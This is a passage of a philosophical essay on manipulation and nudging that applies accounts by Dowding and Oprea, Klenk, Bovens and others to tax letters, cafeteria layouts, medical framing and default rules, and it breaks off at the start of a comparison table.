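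The same distinction applies to the surgeon who says "90% survive". She can regard a high survival rate as a reason to have the operation whether she wants to calm a terrified patient or fill her operating list. If she wants to fill her list, she is hiding something that bears on her intentions. She has no such secret if she wants to calm her patient, but she must still intend to tell him what is relevant. In his place, she would presumably want to know that one patient in ten dies.

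Parmer's grocer offers his customers no reasons. Dowding and Oprea hold that such arrangements generally fail Testimonial Honesty unless the influencer makes the reasons plain, and they grade how manipulative an arrangement is by what an honest explanation of it would have to include. They apply the same standard to businesses and governments. Mark White argues that manipulation by businesses is less objectionable, partly because customers expect it and guard against it. Dowding and Oprea reply that whether an act is manipulative depends on the influencer's intentions, so it remains manipulative even if its targets get better at resisting it.

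### The tax letter

Nick Down, a British civil servant, was responsible for collecting £600 million in unpaid personal income tax. He approached the Behavioural Insights Team, a unit led by David Halpern that applied psychology to public policy. The tax office then added a true sentence to its letters to late payers, saying that nine out of ten taxpayers pay on time. According to Dowding and Oprea, this increased the payment rate by 4.5%.

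To apply Suitable Reasons, a judge has to find out whether Down thinks that other people's prompt payment is a reason to pay. He might, because he thinks it unfair to leave others to pay for services that everyone uses. An official who sent the same letter but thought the figure was irrelevant, and used it only because people hate to be the odd one out, would fail the condition. Dowding and Oprea would look for evidence in Down's published statements, his answers in interviews, and his behaviour when someone tells him what most people do.

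Testimonial Honesty requires that Down believe the sentence is true and relevant, and that he hide nothing that bears on his aims. The aim of a letter about overdue tax is obvious. The figure's relevance is easier to dispute, because a person who cannot afford to pay learns nothing useful from it. Dowding and Oprea find it plausible that the letter meets both conditions but would want more evidence before deciding firmly. The increase in payments is not evidence either way, because the sentence could work equally well whether the official using it was sincere or cynical.

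### Manipulation as negligence

The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks manipulators share a kind of indifference, and that it is a mistake to look for a particular bad intention. Under his 2021 definition, a person acts manipulatively if he aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

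The disregard is for whether the method shows people reasons, not for the outcome. A car salesman may be glad that his customer really needs a car and still ask her to imagine her colleagues' faces when they see it, because appealing to pride sells cars. Klenk says that parents and the designers of nudges often manipulate in this way. They care whether people have good reasons to do what they want them to do, but they choose a method because it works, not because it shows people those reasons. A marketer who puts up a poster about the actual benefits of a new medicine does not manipulate people if he chose the poster to show them reasons for taking it, even if he does not care about the aims of everyone who walks past.

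This makes it possible to manipulate someone without meaning to. The influencer has to want something from the target, but he need not intend to deceive her, exploit a weakness or make her reason badly. Suppose a husband sulks whenever his wife mentions a job in another city. He wants her to turn it down, but he sulks out of habit and has never thought of it as a technique. Klenk would still say that he manipulates her, because he doesn't try to help her see what reasons she has to stay.

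Dowding and Oprea's conditions work less well in this husband's case. Under them, almost anything that moves the target counts as a reason, including the influencer's feelings. The husband regards his unhappiness as a reason for her to stay, and he isn't hiding or inventing it. He seems to meet both conditions, though many people would call him manipulative.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* also states the idea as two conditionals, and counts an influencer as manipulative if he violates either. The first is that he would have chosen a different method if his had not revealed reasons to the target. The second is that the method he chooses does reveal reasons to her. Klenk adds the second to deal with someone who can influence Mr Spock only through written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so even a schemer would never have to choose another method, and he satisfies the first requirement.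 But he also satisfies the second, since his proofs do reveal reasons. The second requirement also catches innocent people, such as a teacher who would gladly switch to a clearer explanation but has not noticed that her pupil is lost. The 2021 definition avoids both problems because it depends only on disregard, and the schemer may not care whether his proofs reveal anything, while the teacher does care whether her explanation helps.

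Critics can object that Klenk's definition covers too much, since many sellers choose their methods simply because those methods sell. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. It is wrong where the setting calls for persuasion, which is why parents may coax a toddler into bed with a game but owe a teenager an explanation. His position is consistent, but a regulator who learns that an advertisement is manipulative in Klenk's sense still has little basis for deciding whether to object to it.

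The accounts can also lead to different verdicts on the tax letter. Suppose the tax office had tried ten sentences and kept the one that brought in the most money. The sentence is true, and Down may sincerely regard it as a good reason to pay, so the letter can meet both of Dowding and Oprea's conditions. For Klenk, the letter is manipulative if the office would have used whichever sentence brought in the most, whether or not it showed anyone a reason to pay. Dowding and Oprea's verdict seems better here, because testing how well an honest statement works does not make it dishonest. But asking, as Klenk does, what the influencer would otherwise have done is a good way to check that honesty. If the office would have sent the same sentence even if only six in ten people paid on time, the sentence was true only by luck, and nobody there intended to give truthful information.

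### Sincere error, mixed motives and hidden intentions

People who spread falsehoods often believe them. Someone who repeats the story that vaccines cause autism, and sincerely thinks it is a reason to refuse vaccines, meets both of Dowding and Oprea's conditions, a result they accept. They think the people who started the misinformation may have manipulated everyone in the chain, and that those who started it are responsible.

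Someone who sincerely believes her message but never checked it may still be to blame, like a surgeon who frightens her patient through an honest mistake. A critic can object that the message leaves listeners less able to deliberate, and correct it, without accusing the speaker of bad faith. Klenk's account also distinguishes between sincere believers by whether they care if their method shows people reasons. One may set out what she takes to be the evidence so that her friends can see the danger. Another, equally convinced, may post the most frightening photograph she can find because fear is effective.

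Mixed motives are harder to deal with because most letters, forms and apps have several authors. For the tax letter, Dowding and Oprea would examine the key decision-makers, Down and the more senior civil servants involved. They also treat manipulation as a matter of degree, since people act for several reasons at once and real cases may only come close to meeting the conditions. Their approach does not settle what to do when the decision-makers' reasons conflict. For example, a benefits manager might want automatic enrolment because she thinks staff should save for old age, while the finance director approves it because a low default contribution limits what the firm has to add.

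A judge can make progress by assessing the enrolment and the rate separately. The manager's reasons explain why the firm enrols people, and the enrolment letter can state them honestly, but the director's reasons explain why the rate is low. If the letter recommends that rate as the right one for most employees, and the director chose it to save the firm money, the recommendation fails Testimonial Honesty, however sincere the manager is about pensions. A self-interested motive matters much less if it made no difference to the design. If the firm would have set the same rate with nothing to save, employees have no grounds to complain that the director was pleased about the cost.

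All of this assumes that a judge can find out the influencer's reasons. Dowding and Oprea point out that leaked memos, court proceedings, regulators and journalists often reveal them. They mention a secret recording in which a former Exxon lobbyist admitted that the company had fought some of the science on climate change and was looking out for its investments.

Conduct is also evidence, but people can easily read too much into it. Dowding and Oprea discuss Fox News commentators who attacked vaccine mandates while the company made its unvaccinated staff, fewer than 10% of the workforce, take daily COVID tests. They think this seems clearly manipulative, but add that a final verdict would need more information about the commentators' beliefs. This caution is important because a company's rules show what its managers thought prudent, and a commentator may disagree with them.

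Asking the influencer is not entirely reliable either, even if he answers honestly. Dowding and Oprea describe an experiment by Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008), who hung one of five messages about saving energy on Californian residents' doors. One only explained how to save energy. The others added that saving it protects the environment, benefits future generations, saves money, or is something most neighbours already do. The message about neighbours reduced electricity use the most, yet residents rated their neighbours' habits as the least important reason for saving energy. If people can be this wrong about what influences them, Down may be wrong about whether the claim about nine in ten taxpayers would influence him.

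Klenk thinks his account makes the problem more manageable, because investigators can model what an influencer would have done in other circumstances. His example is the meditation app Headspace, which sends users "Mindful Moments" notifications. The notifications are manipulative if the designers would still have sent them to keep people using the app, even if the messages gave users no reason to be mindful.

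This is still a question about what the designers were disposed to do, so intentions remain part of the inquiry. But it tells an investigator which records to look for. If a firm tested a notification that explained the benefits of a short meditation against one that just nagged, and kept whichever one more people opened, its records show that it was selecting for opens. Software that makes such choices without a designer is a harder case for both accounts, since it may have no intentions to examine. Where there are people but no records, a regulator should leave open whether they were honest, rather than guess at a motive, and judge the influence by its effect on users' deliberation.

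## Testing whether the person could see the influence

A diner who takes an apple from the eye-level shelf of a cafeteria knows where the apples are. She may not know that their position affects what people pick, or that the manager put them there for that reason. In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas (2023) distinguish three kinds of fact: environmental facts describe the arrangement, effect facts describe how it affects people's choices, and nudger facts describe who arranged it and why. The third test covers all three kinds, because a diner who knows only where the apples are has little reason to reconsider taking one.

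Visibility matters most when an influence raises few other objections. For example, a broadcaster might use a single subliminal message to correct a viewer's neglect of her savings by exactly the right amount. If he sincerely thinks she should save, the remaining objection is that she had no chance of noticing what he was doing.

Writers on nudging have proposed several standards of transparency. The weakest requires only that the influencer be ready to defend the influence, and the most demanding requires a notice every time someone uses it. The more demanding standards generally give the target more information, but a nudge can meet one of them without meeting the weaker ones. For example, a secretive official may use a nudge that everyone recognizes.

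### Being ready to defend the influence

Thaler and Sunstein take their publicity principle, that policy-makers may use only influences they could and would defend in public, from the political philosopher John Rawls. They argue that a government faces embarrassment or worse if people discover a policy it cannot defend, and that officials who adopt such a policy wrong citizens by treating them as tools, much as liars do. They recommend the principle to private bodies as well as governments.

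The principle requires only that influencers be willing to explain their influence openly, so they need not publish anything. It works well in the case of a finance director who sets a low default pension contribution to save the firm money. If he would be unwilling to tell staff why the rate is low, he should not use it, and a judge can conclude this without asking how much the staff understand about defaults.

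Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, object that a straightforward paternalist could meet the principle. The political philosopher T. M. Wilkinson similarly worries that some governments readily defend manipulative policies. Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, quote his doubt that publicity and transparency together would remove a government's motive and opportunity to manipulate. For example, a minister could announce that exaggerated adverts about benefit fraud work better than accurate ones, and that the savings justify them. He would meet the principle, but his adverts would mislead everyone who missed the announcement.

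A defender might tighten the principle by requiring the minister to persuade the public as well as address it. That would stop some unpopular policies, but a majority may be content for a government to manipulate a minority. The principle also does nothing for the target at the moment of choice because, as De Marco and Douglas point out, an official's willingness to explain a nudge does not help anyone notice it.

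### Announcing the technique

Several critics therefore want governments to disclose their efforts to shape people's choices. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom De Marco and Douglas quote, think officials should do this even if the efforts then work less well. In a 2009 essay, the philosopher Luc Bovens distinguished two kinds of openness. Type transparency means that a government tells citizens it will use a certain kind of influence, and token transparency means that people can see each instance of it.

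Type transparency requires an actual announcement, but only a general one. This standard suits the letters that told late taxpayers how many others pay on time. If the tax office has said publicly that it puts such sentences in its reminders, journalists and members of parliament can debate the practice, and a late payer who has read about it may recognise the technique in her own letter.

Bovens thinks that disclosing an influence is not enough, because a government could openly admit to using subliminal messages and they would be no more acceptable. Thaler and Sunstein agree about subliminal advertising, because it is invisible and so impossible to monitor. That is a stricter standard than their publicity principle. A viewer who has been told that subliminal messages are in use still cannot tell which programme carried one or whether it affected her.

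How much an announcement helps also depends on what it includes and who hears it. Ivanković and Engelen note that an influencer can separately disclose the goal, technique, time and place, and supposed mechanism, so type and token transparency are the ends of a continuum. A health ministry might say only that public cafeterias will promote healthier food, or it might list the shelves that staff will rearrange on Monday. Even the full list may reach legislators and newspapers without reaching the diners. It would then help people hold the ministry to account, but the diners would know no more than before when they chose their lunch.

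### What a watchful person could unmask

Bovens asks for token transparency in principle, which means that a watchful person must be able to identify the intention behind a particular nudge and raise the alarm if the government is exceeding its mandate. He does not require a notice beside every nudge, partly because he thinks that many work best when people are unaware of them. The cafeteria meets this standard because a diner who thought about shelf height could work out what the manager intended, even though most diners never think about it. A subliminal message fails because the flash is too brief to perceive, however closely someone watches.

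The political theorist Andreas Schmidt adds that detecting a nudge and understanding its purpose should not take unreasonable effort. He thinks most nudges can meet this condition, and that many other policies are harder to detect and understand.

Bovens's standard works less well for the surgeon who says "90% survive". A watchful patient can work out that 10% die, and she can guess that the surgeon wants her to agree to the operation. If "intention" means only the wish for agreement, the surgeon passes even when she is trying to fill her operating list. If it also includes her reason for wanting agreement, the surgeon fails even when she only wants to calm a terrified patient, because her words are the same in both cases and even a watchful patient can't tell the motive from them.

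The standard also depends on how watchful people have to be. Ivanković and Engelen complain that Bovens and Schmidt never fully explain this, and they consider several answers. One is to permit only nudges that an ordinary person would notice without special effort. Citizens would need no training, but this rules out many useful nudges that people could spot with a little knowledge. The opposite answer is to train everyone to spot nudges. That would take constant effort and might not work, since people who think carefully remain susceptible to some frames. It would also undermine much of the purpose of nudging, since part of the appeal of a good default is that people with limited attention can leave it alone and think about something else.

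A third possibility is to rely on experts who watch the government and warn everybody else. Bovens welcomes such watchdogs but wants ordinary people to be able to unmask manipulation for themselves. Experts also cannot prevent what Christian Coons and Michael Weber call nudge stacking, in which people face so many nudges that they could not keep track of them even if someone exposed every one.

Ivanković and Engelen prefer a "democratic" conception, on which people need the opportunity to become watchful when something matters to them. They set four conditions for it:

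- Schools or other bodies teach people the basics of how biases and choice architecture affect decisions.
- The government publishes a register of the nudges it uses, with their aims, much as it publishes its laws.
- Citizens debate those aims and can refuse further nudges.
- Enough experts in each field watch for nudges that nobody has authorised.

Someone who objects to the state encouraging healthy eating could then look up the technique and avoid it, while someone who is happy with it could ignore how the cafeteria shelves are arranged. As the register becomes more detailed, type transparency gets closer in principle to Bovens's token transparency, because a person who knows what to look for can recognise instances of the technique.

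This seems a reasonable amount to expect of citizens dealing with a government, but the register would not list what a private cafeteria or a surgeon does, and a patient in a consulting room has no time to check one. Ivanković and Engelen accept that even educated people find physicians' framing hard to detect, and hope that health experts will watch for it.

They also draw on the philosopher Yashar Saghai's claim that people with strong and settled preferences tend to notice when something is pushing them against those preferences. A committed vegetarian would probably notice being steered toward a ham sandwich. A recruit who has never thought about how much to save is less likely to notice a push, and people like her may be the easiest to influence. A judge should therefore ask what this particular group could notice in the time they had, without assuming they were as alert as someone who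 already knew what she wanted.

### Recognising the aim and the means

Hansen and Jespersen propose a criterion that depends less on the target's watchfulness. A nudge is epistemically transparent if the influencer can reasonably expect the target to recognise its aim and how it works as a result of the nudge itself. The influencer must therefore design the nudge to reveal both, rather than rely on a register or on citizens being clever enough to work them out.

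The criterion can separate one default from another. If an office sets its printers to print on both sides, anyone who collects a document sees what has changed and can guess that the aim is to save paper. If a country registers everyone as an organ donor unless they object, many people never realise that there is a default. Hansen and Jespersen count the printer setting as transparent and the donor rule as non-transparent.

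They combine this distinction with one from dual-process theory in psychology, between automatic thinking, which is fast and effortless, and reflective thinking, which is slow and deliberate. In their view, every nudge acts on automatic thinking, but only some then engage reflective thinking, and only those influence what they call a choice. Combining the two distinctions gives four types of nudge, and they offer separate advice for each.

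| | Transparent | Non-transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Engages reflective thinking | A fly painted in a urinal to improve men's aim. Generally acceptable, though the influencer answers for the mild disturbance. | Wording a medical risk to steer a patient's decision. Generally to be avoided unless the individual explicitly consents to that instance. |
| Works through automatic behaviour | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane. Generally acceptable if the influencer would defend it publicly and people can easily complain. | Smaller plates in a cafeteria to reduce how much people eat. The influencer should actively disclose it and perhaps seek general consent. |

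The fly catches a man's eye automatically, but he can see what the designer wants before he decides whether to aim at it. Passengers relax without deciding to, but they can easily tell why the airline is playing soft music. Smaller plates exploit the habit of filling a plate and finishing it, and diners are unlikely to notice the influence. The classification does not settle whether smaller plates make people eat less.

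Hansen and Jespersen advise an employer that changes the plates to tell staff what it has changed and why. Employees who notice they are snacking between meals could then connect this with the smaller lunches and raise it with the employer. Hansen and Jespersen are strictest about the medical frame because the patient is held responsible for the result. She thinks the matter over and decides, so everyone treats the choice as hers, although the surgeon steered her towards it without her knowledge. They allow a possible exception where such a nudge enforces an important law and breaking that law could directly harm other people.

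Hansen and Jespersen's criterion counts a nudge as transparent even if the person recognises it only after it has worked. They describe a trial in Philadelphia in which planners put illusions of speed bumps on half a mile of road. Drivers' average speed fell from 38 miles per hour, 13 above the limit, to 23 a month later. A driver sees the trick as soon as he passes over the first flat "bump", so the nudge counts as transparent, but by then he has already braked. Ivanković and Engelen call this transparency after the fact and distinguish it from transparency beforehand. Repetition can turn the first kind into the second, since a driver who knows the road will expect the illusion.

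Recognising a nudge late does little harm on a road, where drivers lose a few seconds. It does much more harm when someone is buying a house or choosing a course of study, and Ivanković and Engelen think it is not permissible in those cases for a person to fall for such a nudge even once. A buyer who sees through a sales technique while driving home with a signed contract has recognised both its aim and its means, but too late to help her. For decisions that are hard to reverse, a judge should require that the target could have seen the influence before committing.

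In notes for a 2017 conference panel, where he goes by his first name (Pelle, 2017), Hansen made the criterion stricter by requiring that people be able to infer who designed the nudge as well as its aim and means. This helps with a cafeteria shelf, because a diner may reasonably react differently to a dietitian's arrangement and a snack company's. He also treats transparency as an empirical matter that varies with people's abilities. A researcher could ask diners what the manager had done and why, but the answers would not establish how many diners must get it right or how much effort it is fair to expect of them. Applying the word "reasonably" in the original definition therefore still requires judgement.

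### If there are not two kinds of thinking

Ivanković and Engelen use the vocabulary of dual-process theory but note that behavioural scientists contest it. Hansen and Jespersen, who also use it, caution that reflective thinking always depends on material from automatic processes and that some nudges will be hard to place in their table. Pelle adds that automatic processes need not be unconscious. For example, people often answer an easier question in place of a difficult one, but someone who knows about this habit can sometimes notice it and reject the answer.

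If the theory is wrong, the table's columns still hold, because whether a passenger can tell why the airline plays music does not depend on how many kinds of mental process she has. The rows would be harder to defend, as would the claim that a frame manipulates choice while a smaller plate manipulates only behaviour. Even if the theory is right, one nudge can belong in both rows. The same pension default can enrol a recruit who reads the letter and decides to stay, and a colleague who never opens it, though only the recruit has reflected on the choice.

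The different advice for frames and plates can rest on a more ordinary consideration, which is who bears responsibility for the outcome. A patient signs a consent form, and the hospital will treat the operation as her decision if it goes badly, but nobody holds a diner responsible for the amount of rice on her plate. A judge who doubts the psychology can therefore demand more openness when the person being influenced will also be held responsible.

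### Requiring a notice every time

The most demanding standard is full token transparency, under which the influencer points out each instance of influence as it happens. A surgeon meets it if she says, "I have told you that 90% survive, which sounds better than saying that 10% die, and I want you to consider both." Her patient then knows the survival rate, the likely effect of the wording, and what the surgeon is trying to do.

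The standard becomes absurd when applied to small matters. A cafeteria would need separate signs for the height of the fruit, the size of the plates and the order of the dishes. Ivanković and Engelen observe that nobody expects this of other policies, since laws and taxes apply all the time without anyone announcing them each time. So many notices could also make it harder for people to deliberate, because they might miss the one that mattered.

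A notice also does not always make the influence itself visible. Hansen and Jespersen argue that a strict demand for visibility can put a designer in an impossible position. A caterer, for example, has to buy plates of some size, and she may believe that people eat less from smaller ones. If she ignores this belief, she neglects her customers' health, but if she acts on it, she influences them in a way they cannot see. This is a problem only if diners must notice the effect as it happens. If they only need to know what she did and why, she can buy the smaller plates and put up a sign explaining her choice.

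### What an honest explanation would have to include

Two cafeterias can look alike and still differ in a way that matters. In one, the manager puts a low-sugar yoghurt at eye level because she thinks it is better for her customers. In the other, the manager sells the eye-level shelf to the highest bidder, who happens to make the same yoghurt. Diners are equally likely to take the yoghurt in either place. A watchful diner would probably guess that health was the reason in both, and she would be wrong about the second.

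The hypothetical disclosure test is designed for such cases. It belongs to the account that requires Suitable Reasons and Testimonial Honesty, and it grades manipulation by what the influencer would have to say if they honestly stated their full reasons. The first manager would have to say that the yoghurt is at eye level because it contains less sugar and she wants people to eat less sugar. A diner can weigh that, and the manager regards it as a reason to choose the yoghurt. The second manager would have to say that the yoghurt is there because its maker paid the most. That gives no one a reason to eat it and might prompt a diner to check the other shelves.

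The second arrangement is therefore more manipulative, though it has the same effect on what people buy. The first is not entirely innocent while the manager gives no explanation, but she could fix that with a sign. Its only drawback is that it might put off customers who dislike advice about sugar, and they would benefit from it too. A diner who needs to gain weight after an illness would learn that the manager had not arranged the shelf with her in mind.

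This test differs from the publicity principle, which De Marco and Douglas call "hypothetical disclosure transparency". An influencer meets that principle by being willing to explain the influence, whereas this test depends on what the explanation would contain. The second manager may be willing to tell anyone who asks that he sells shelf space, since many shops do. That would meet the publicity principle, but his explanation gives diners no reason to choose the yoghurt.

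Under the test, disclosure also differs from discovery. If a diner finds out for herself that the shelf was for sale, she can protect herself, but the manager has been no more honest with her than with anyone else. If he puts up a sign saying so, he has stopped hiding his reason. A manager with both motives would have to state both if both affected where the yoghurt went.

One weakness of this test, as of any test of reasons, is that a judge has to find out what the reasons were. It also does not show whether anybody could have seen the influence, so it cannot replace the other standards. It is most useful to the designers, who know their reasons and can write out the sign before they arrange the shelf. If an accurate sign would put people off, the arrangement depends on customers not knowing why it is there.

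### Seeing an influence and resisting it

Many writers value transparency because they think it lets people resist. De Marco and Douglas break this argument into three premises. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist, it is easy to resist only if the target can easily become aware of it, and the target can easily become aware of it only if it is transparent. So a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent. They dispute the second premise, which Saghai includes in his account of what makes a nudge easy to resist.

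In their main example, a chief executive called Giovanni wants his employees to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks, so he has the cafeteria staff put them at eye level and does not tell the office workers. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years to keep his athletic build, looks for and buys something healthier. He does not know that the position of food affects people's choices, and he could not easily have found out what Giovanni was doing. He still seems to have resisted the nudge easily.

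One objection is that Jacob resisted nothing, because the snacks never tempted him. De Marco and Douglas reply with the case of Liliana, a colleague on a diet, whom the display does tempt. She reminds herself why she is dieting and that one exception will make the next one easier, and she leaves the snack behind. An opponent could say that she has overcome her temptation without undoing the nudge's effect on her. To address this, De Marco and Douglas give another version, in which she imagines that the chocolate pudding is mud and her desire for it fades. She knows nothing about Giovanni's plan in either version.

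A more serious objection is that resisting a nudge means intending to defy it, which nobody can do without knowing the nudge is there. De Marco and Douglas accept that this is one way to resist, but deny that it is the only way or the one that matters morally. Suppose a cafeteria puts salads at eye level, and a customer who cannot detect the nudge feels only a slight pull toward them and easily buys the pie she wanted. If resistance required defiance, she could not have resisted, and the nudge would be impermissible or at least seriously objectionable. That is hard to believe, since she could act on her own values with almost no effort.

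This reply defeats the claim that awareness is necessary. But Jacob and Liliana both already have a firm aim that conflicts with the nudge, so they can resist it without being aware of it. A patient who has never considered the operation has no such aim, and neither does a recruit who doesn't know what a sensible contribution would be. Either of them will probably avoid being steered only if something alerts her to the frame or the default. De Marco and Douglas limit their argument to individual nudges and targets, and think that whether transparency helps must be settled case by case.

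They also doubt that openness generally makes a nudge easier to resist. An employer might tell recruits that it enrols them automatically to increase their savings. Some will take this as a recommendation from people who know more about pensions than they do, and become less likely to opt out. Experiments on disclosed defaults are relevant to how often this happens. But if a recruit stays because she has considered the employer's stated reason and finds it convincing, her staying doesn't show that the default overpowered her.

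More troublingly, a person may be aware of an influence and still be unable to resist it. Coons and Weber imagine someone who learns that another person is about to inject her with a love potion by force. Knowing this does not help her resist, and may make things worse because she can feel herself losing control. Some ordinary influences are a little like this. A passenger may recognise the purpose of the soft music and relax anyway, which is harmless if she wanted a calm flight. Ivanković and Engelen conclude that governments have strong reasons not to use nudges that people cannot resist even after being told about them.

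### Whether legitimate influence has to be visible

Transparency alone does not make influence legitimate. Pelle takes manipulation to mean underhanded, deceptive or abusive tactics, and so concludes that a transparent nudge cannot be manipulative. But most people would call a teenager's nagging manipulative, even though it is not underhanded and need not be abusive. An employer can also admit that it made its opt-out form slow to fill in so that people would stay in the pension scheme, and staff who want to leave would still have to fill it in.

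An influence can be legitimate without being transparent. When a surgeon gives both figures, their order may slightly affect her patient without the patient suspecting it. If she did not choose the order for its effect and leaves time for questions, she seems to have done nothing wrong. An influence may also be manipulative but justified. Ivanković and Engelen would allow a road authority to paint fake potholes before a dangerous bend without warning drivers, because the lives at stake outweigh the drivers' interest in knowing.

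That exception needs limits, since almost any policy-maker can claim to be acting for an important cause. The pothole illusions fit it well because the danger is plain, drivers lose very little, and most would agree to the trick if asked beforehand. The authority could also tell the public that it uses such illusions without revealing which bends have them. Keeping the whole practice secret would need a justification beyond the danger at any one bend.

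Visibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for influence to be legitimate, but when an influence is hidden, the influencer should have to explain it. People who can see an influence can allow for it, ask about the motive and complain. Those who cannot see it depend on the influencer's honesty and on whoever else is watching. The influencer needs a stronger explanation if the person has no settled aim or cannot reverse the choice. A diner who never notices why the yoghurt is at eye level can buy something else tomorrow, but a patient who learns about the other figure after her operation cannot reconsider her consent.

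## Applying the tests to default rules

In the early 1990s, New Jersey and Pennsylvania gave every driver a choice between a cheaper car insurance policy and a more expensive one that included the right to sue. Drivers who did nothing got the cheaper policy in New Jersey and the more expensive one in Pennsylvania. *Smart Defaults* (Smith, Goldstein and Johnson, 2009) reports that 21% of drivers in New Jersey bought the right to sue, compared with 70% in Pennsylvania. It estimates the extra spending in Pennsylvania at $140 million a year.

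Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways, but a gap of 49 percentage points is hard to explain without the default. Nobody lied to these drivers or took an option away from them. Whether the default left them less able to choose depends on why so many kept it.

### Why people keep a default

People often read a default as advice. A driver may assume that the state picked the policy that suits most people, or that most people choose it. If she is right, she has learned something useful. If nobody chose the default with drivers in mind, she is worse placed than before because she now has a false belief. Smith and colleagues add that wary shoppers may see a seller's default as manipulation and reject it, so a misleading default is most likely to harm people who trust the seller.

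Effort and inertia can make a choice harder to revise without changing what the target knows. For example, a recruit may want to leave her employer's pension scheme but never get round to finding the form. If she never thinks about the pension at all, she has not deliberated, so she cannot have deliberated badly. But effort does not fully explain the effect of defaults. In an online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, keeping the default took as many clicks as changing it, yet 42% of participants agreed to donate their organs when they had to opt in, and 82% remained donors when they had to opt out.

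The remaining explanation is that people measure losses relative to the default. They tend to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, and they may treat whatever the default provides as already theirs. Suppose the right to sue is worth $100 to a driver and adds $150 to her premium, and she counts every loss double. In New Jersey, buying the right means gaining $100 and losing $150, which feels like $300, so she declines. In Pennsylvania, giving it up means losing $100, which feels like $200, to save $150, so she keeps it. She thinks about the same policies at the same prices in both states, but the default changes her decision.

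Of the three causes, this one harms deliberation the most, because thinking harder does not necessarily help. The driver in Pennsylvania pays $50 more than the right is worth to her, and nothing about the policy justifies the extra cost. An implied recommendation can leave her better off if it is sincere and well informed, and inertia does little harm if she can easily switch later.

### How large the effects are

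The best-known evidence on pensions comes from one American company that began enrolling new employees in its 401(k) plan automatically. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired before and after the change. Chicago Booth's *Savings in America* reports that automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new employees. Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, cites a rise from 49% to 86% in one plan.

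Many employees the company enrolled also kept its default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice. As a result, many employees missed some of the employer contributions they would have received if they had saved more.

A low default rate can reduce total saving. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes a passage in which Madrian and Shea say that, in their simulations, this could happen after only a few years. Suppose that everyone at a firm earns the same. Under opt-in, half the staff join and save 7% of their pay, or 3.5% of the payroll. Under automatic enrolment, 90% are enrolled and all stay at the default rate of 3%, so they save 2.7% of the payroll. Saving is almost a quarter lower even though participation has nearly doubled.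 An employer that judges its default by how many people are enrolled would miss the fall in saving.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, defaults shifted decisions by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In a summary for general readers, Columbia Business School says this means people choose the pre-selected one of two options about 27 percent more often.

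The results behind that average varied widely. White and colleagues (2021) note in *The Limits of Defaults* that the meta-analysis reported a heterogeneity statistic, I², of 98%, meaning that nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Many studies found that making an action the default had no effect, or made people less likely to take it. Time pressure may partly explain the variation. In White and colleagues' own experiments, defaults helped more when people had to decide quickly, and made little or no difference when they had longer. If that holds generally, a deadline beside a pre-selected option both adds pressure and makes the default more powerful.

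Researchers also disagree about how far publication bias has inflated such figures. Journals are more likely to publish studies of nudges that worked than of nudges that failed, so an average of published results may be too high. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of all kinds of choice architecture and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for this bias in *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (2022) and estimated an effect of 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covered 126 trials by two American government nudge units, in which nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals.

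These averages combine defaults with reminders, labels and reworded letters, so they don't show that pension defaults fail. Maier and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive for the group of techniques that includes defaults. The insurance and pension evidence also comes from what large numbers of people did with their own money. A benefits manager can reasonably expect automatic enrolment to raise participation a good deal, but an effect of 0.68 is not a safe assumption for a new default in an unfamiliar setting.

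### Whether a default gives people a reason

If people follow defaults because they take them as advice, defaults may be closer to persuasion than critics suppose. The philosopher Neil Levy argued in 2019 that nudges such as defaults don't bypass reason, because they give people reasons, including some that people respond to without being aware of them. On this view, a recruit who keeps the default rate is responding to evidence that someone thought it suitable. Levy adds that unconscious habits of following such cues often serve people better than conscious reasoning does.

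Dowding and Oprea accept that anything that moves a person can count as a reason, but deny that this means the influencer isn't manipulating them. They count a default as an honest recommendation only if the target can tell that it is a recommendation and the influencer sincerely endorses it. Singapore's government, for example, writes to citizens and permanent residents over 21 about its rule making them organ donors unless they object. If officials believe what the letter says in favour of donation, the default is not manipulative. If a government said nothing and citizens never learned of the rule, the default would be manipulative on this account, though only mildly so if officials sincerely thought donation was right.

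Online shops often fail the other half of the requirement. A customer who buys a camera may see the question "Would you like to protect your purchase?" with "yes" already selected in green. The shop is clearly recommending the warranty, but its managers may not think it is worth buying.

This reply seems right about honesty, and Levy's argument also doesn't fit every reason people have for keeping a default. It fits a recruit who trusts her employer's judgement, but not one who never opened the letter or who stays in the scheme only because leaving feels like a loss. It works even less well for ballot papers, which Levy also has in mind. Voters who know little about the candidates tend to favour names near the top, but a candidate's place on the list is no evidence of merit. We can test whether a default works as advice by asking what people would do if they learned it had been set by a coin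 toss. Those who took it as a recommendation would lose their reason to keep it, while those who kept it through inertia would probably still keep it.

### A pension and a pre-ticked box

An employer might automatically enrol recruits in its pension, deducting 5% of their pay and adding 3% itself. A month before the first deduction, it would send each recruit a one-page letter that gives these figures, explains why enrolment is automatic, and includes an opt-out form that takes two minutes to complete. Anyone who opted out within a month of the first deduction would get their money back.

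Suppose an airline's payment page has a pre-ticked box that adds travel insurance for £18. The box sits below the luggage options, and a clock gives the passenger ten minutes to book. The airline earns a commission on every policy, and its managers don't know whether a given passenger needs one.

| Test | Pension default | Pre-ticked insurance |
|---|---|---|
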